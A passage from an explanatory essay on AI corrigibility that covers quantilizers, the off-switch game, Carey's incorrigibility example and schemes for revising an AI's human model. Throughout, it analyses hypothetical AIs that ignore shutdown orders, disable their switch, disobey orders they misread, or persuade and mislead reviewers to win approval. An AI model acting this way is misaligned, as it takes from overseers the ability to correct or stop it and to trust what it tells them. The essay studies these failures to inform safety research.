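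Weaker selection also makes an AI less useful. If scores follow a bell curve, an action from the top 1% averages about 2.7 standard deviations above the mean, compared with about 4.9 for the best of a million. The loss is greater for tasks that people almost never accomplish. If an ordinary person would find a cure for a disease one time in a billion, a quantilizer is likely to find it only if q is about one in a billion. The limit on harm is then a billion times the ordinary level.

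The limit also weakens over a long series of decisions. With q = 0.01, two separate choices can make a particular pair of actions 10,000 times as likely as before, and ten can make a particular series 10^20 times as likely. For example, a shopping robot might buy several cleaning products that are safe separately but poisonous when mixed. *quantilal control for finite mdps* extends the method to series of decisions by treating the unknown harm as a penalty at each step. This can cover the cleaning products only if the description of each step includes what the robot has already bought.

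The ordinary range would probably come from a learned imitation, which is itself a human model. If the imitation takes a harmful action ten times as often as Anna would, the limit on that harm is ten times as high. The quantilizer might also hand its work to a more dangerous AI. *Embedded Agency* points out that a quantilizer has no special reason to make its successors quantilizers. MIRI had suggested that a quantilizer would seldom delegate to an optimiser if people in the ordinary range seldom did. That is less reassuring if the range comes from engineers whose job is to build optimisers.

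According to a comment on the newsletter of the research group Forethought, how to train a quantilizer is an open problem. If q, the top fraction of actions it chooses from, is moderate, a program could draw a few hundred actions from an imitation and pick one of the best few at random. If q is one in a billion, the program would need billions of draws.

### A switch that the AI has reason to leave alone

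*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studied whether an AI would let a person stop it. The AI's goal is to achieve whatever the person values, but it is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the AI off. Being off has a value of 0.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. The AI's choices are worth:

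- acting at once: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2
- switching itself off: 0
- proposing and waiting, if the person is reliable: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will block the action only if it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that if the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better when the AI thinks the action could turn out good or bad. Even an AI that is 99% sure that an action is worth +10 should wait, since it expects 9.9 from waiting and 9.7 from acting.

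The person's decision has to depend on how good the action is. If she pressed the switch at random, the AI would learn nothing about the action from it, and waiting for her decision would never be better than both of the other choices.

Now suppose the AI is 99% sure of +10, sees a 1% chance of −20, and thinks the person decides wrongly one time in five:

- acting at once: 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7
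- proposing and waiting: 0.99 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.2 × 20 ≈ 7.9

The AI therefore acts without asking. With these values and this error rate, it stops asking once it is more than about 89% sure.

That is the right decision if the AI's beliefs are correct. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. But an AI with a wrong model of the person follows the same reasoning. If the real chance of +10 is only 0.6, acting is worth −2 to her, whereas asking would have been worth 3.2 even if she errs one time in five.

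For an AI whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve, the advantage of waiting over the better alternative is

σ²s − |μ|c

Here μ is the value the AI expects from the action, and σ² is the variance, which measures the AI's uncertainty. The number s is the average rate at which the person's chance of approving rises with the action's value, and c is the chance that she overrules the AI's best guess. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting if her decisions track the action's value. However, designers can't just make the AI very unsure, because an AI that is less certain than its evidence warrants becomes less useful, especially when it has many options.

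An AI that defines good by a fixed model of a human, and already knows the model's output, has no uncertainty left about what is good. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that such an AI defers only to a person who never decides wrongly. In Leake's scheme, the AI would at first be unsure what Cindy would have answered, so an objection from the living Cindy would be useful evidence. Her objections would matter less as the AI got better at working out the answer without her.

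In the game, the person is also the only source of information about what she wants. If the AI had other sources, such as her old letters, it might disable the switch, read the letters and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) lists the absence of other sources among the conditions for deference, along with well-judged uncertainty and a person whose decisions are informative enough. Dylan Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP that such games are mainly a tool for analysis. He did not think building them into AI with the methods of the time would meaningfully reduce the risk of catastrophe, because those methods could not track uncertainty well enough for very advanced systems.

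### When the truth is not among the possibilities

Uncertainty gives an AI a reason to let people switch it off only if the possibilities it considers include the true one. Carey (2017) shows this in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* with a game in which a risky action is worth +2 to half of people and −50 to the other half, while a safe action is worth 1 to everyone. The AI does not know which kind of person it serves. In one case out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus, so the AI believes the risky action is worth either +2 or +54.

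The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both figures are greater than 1. According to its model, both kinds of person want the risky action, so it treats an order to take the safe one as a slip and learns nothing from her orders about which kind she is. The loss of 50 in 5% of cases lowers her average result by 2.5. She never gains more than 2, so her average result is negative whatever she does.

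Carey considers several repairs:

- Simply adding a shutdown command does not help, because the faulty AI expects to do more good by continuing.
- Forcing the AI to obey the command helps until it finds a way to avoid the point where she can give it.
- A large reward for shutting down makes the AI obey, but a correctly working AI then shuts down too and does nothing useful. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists among the requirements for a safe switch that the AI should neither block its use nor force it.
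- Designers can instead pay the AI for shutting down exactly what it expected to earn by continuing from that point. This works if avoiding the switch costs the AI a little, but fails if it gains a little, for example by using the switch's parts for something else.

Carey concluded that designers need a small, separate shutdown module, simple enough to verify, that works even if the rest of the AI contains serious mistakes. The AI must also have no reason to remove it. He thought this feasible but left the design to others.

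Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined less drastic faults in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They showed that when people make mistakes, an AI that uses all their orders to infer what they want can do better than one that obeys every order. The first AI must sometimes disobey to do better, and as it learns, it comes to follow only the orders that are best.

That result assumes a correct model. Suppose an AI driver's model of Anna includes speed and cost but not safety, and she orders a slower, more expensive route to avoid an icy road. No combination of speed and cost preferences would explain her order, so the AI treats it as a mistake. In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that an AI whose model left out relevant considerations disobeyed too much and could do worse than a blindly obedient AI. An AI whose model included irrelevant considerations obeyed more than it needed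 to but still did better than the blindly obedient one. They therefore advise designers to include too many considerations rather than too few.

An AI that rewrites itself might create such a gap later. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) argues that such an AI could discard concepts such as consent because they add nothing to its reward, and that corrections involving consent would then look like noise to it. The argument is theoretical, and the paper does not test it on deployed systems.

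Milli and colleagues also proposed a trial period in which the AI obeys every order and checks how often its model can explain an individual order. If the model fails too often, the AI continues to obey. In simulations with a trial of ten orders, this helped when the model was missing considerations and did no lasting harm otherwise. Carey replied that the trial would miss some faults. For example, an AI might be unable to distinguish a good action from a bad one. It would see Anna choose "the action" every time and predict her perfectly, then perform the bad action once the trial ended. If the good action was shutting down, the AI may permanently ignore orders to shut down.

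Later work tries to make correction depend less on the AI's model of people. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the off-switch result needs an AI that is already trying to maximise what a person values, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. It offers a way to change any goal into one that accepts updates. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI a small set of separate utility functions and proves that this is enough to secure correction in a one-step game where the person and the AI have different information. Garber and colleagues devised that version of the game. According to *The Oversight Game* (2025), they found that private information can lead even an AI with the right goals to resist shutdown. For instance, an AI pilot that has detected an engine fault might ignore a passenger who tells it not to land.

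*The Veto Variable* proposes a penalty for acting without permission that does not depend on the AI's goal. In the example of the AI that is 99% sure, a penalty of 2 would reduce the expected value of acting from 9.7 to 7.7, just below the 7.9 for asking. But if the stakes were ten times as high, the gap between acting and asking would be about 18 before the penalty, and a penalty of 2 would not be enough to make asking the better choice.

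### A channel that works both ways

A person can correct only the mistakes she finds out about, and the AI often controls what she finds out. In the first off-switch example, a reliable veto raised the value of the AI's proposal from −2 to 6. If the AI could describe every proposal so attractively that she always approved, the value would fall back to −2, even though the switch still worked.

An AI that recognised its own uncertainty would have no reason to persuade her to approve, since an informed veto serves its goal better. But the overconfident AI expects 7.9 if it asks honestly and 9.7 if it can make sure she approves. Requiring it to get permission before acting therefore gives it a reason to persuade her.

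*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* describes a similar dilemma for a hypothetical AI that acquires its desires gradually from a reward. If learning continues, the AI's desires fit the reward more and more closely, including its faults. If the reward includes human feedback, the AI might eventually kidnap raters' families to get good ratings. If learning stops, the AI has to apply what it has learned to situations that nobody foresaw. The essay treats both options as dangerous and offers no solution.

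A human model raises the same problem, and designers could leave it fixed, revise it on set dates, or have the AI consult people all the time:

| Arrangement | How long a missed error lasts | What the AI could gain by influencing people |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | Indefinitely, unless the definition provides for its own correction | No change in its goal |
| Scheduled revision | At least until the next review | An easier goal after the review |
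| Continuous deference | Until people notice it | Approval or an easier goal at any time |

With a fixed model, the main danger is extrapolation error. The same essay imagines an AI that has learned to want "human flourishing". People judge whether a strange new future would count as flourishing by consulting their own moral reactions, but the AI would have only its learned associations. A commenter doubted that this difference was so great, because current language models already reason about fairly unfamiliar cases using moral ideas learned from human culture. The essay had already answered a similar objection by arguing that the internet is full of science fiction, so many futures that seem strange are familiar to these models.

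Scheduled revision limits how long an error lasts. If an error appears at a random time and reviewers always catch it, six-monthly reviews leave it in place for three months on average. The AI can't change the model between reviews, but it can influence what the reviewers will know and believe when they meet. This could happen without any plan to deceive. In an experiment by Wen, Zhong and colleagues, people approved more of a language model's wrong answers after it had trained on a flawed reward. Designers could choose reviewers who have had no contact with the AI and give them evidence that it did not select, but those reviewers would still be judging a world that the AI had already changed.

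The essay suggests that human compassion relies on selective updating. People learn what compassion involves mainly when others are present, and do not unlearn it when they can benefit by harming someone far away. An AI could similarly accept corrections only under conditions that are hard to fake, but its designers would have to specify those conditions correctly, and the AI would have a reason to fake them.

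Continuous deference is closest to how companies run AI systems now. Hadfield-Menell told AXRP that only academics collect data, stop, and then test the result, while real systems keep adapting. There has also been some technical progress. *The Oversight Game* reports that Assistance Zero, a 2025 system, could help a player in Minecraft while considering more than 10^400 possible goals. This is good evidence that an AI can handle uncertainty about a person's goal on a large scale, but what a player wants to build in Minecraft is a much narrower question than what is good.

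Watching a person for longer does not always settle what she wants. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that an AI can remain unsure even if the person never makes a mistake. If every good first step towards soup is also a good first step towards pasta, an AI that sees Anna fill a saucepan can't be sure she wants soup. She could help by choosing actions that reveal her goal, but then she has to anticipate how the AI will interpret them. People also have limited time to supervise, so *The Oversight Game* studies when an AI should ask for their attention.

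These arrangements have been compared more by argument than by measurement. Designers could combine them with weaker optimisation, such as a quantilizer, which would limit both the harm an error does before the next review and the chance that the AI misleads the reviewers. If one ordinary proposal in 100,000 contained a serious deception, the chance that a proposal from a quantilizer with q = 0.01 contained one would be at most 1 in 1,000. An AI that made 1,000 proposals between reviews could still deceive people about once on average.
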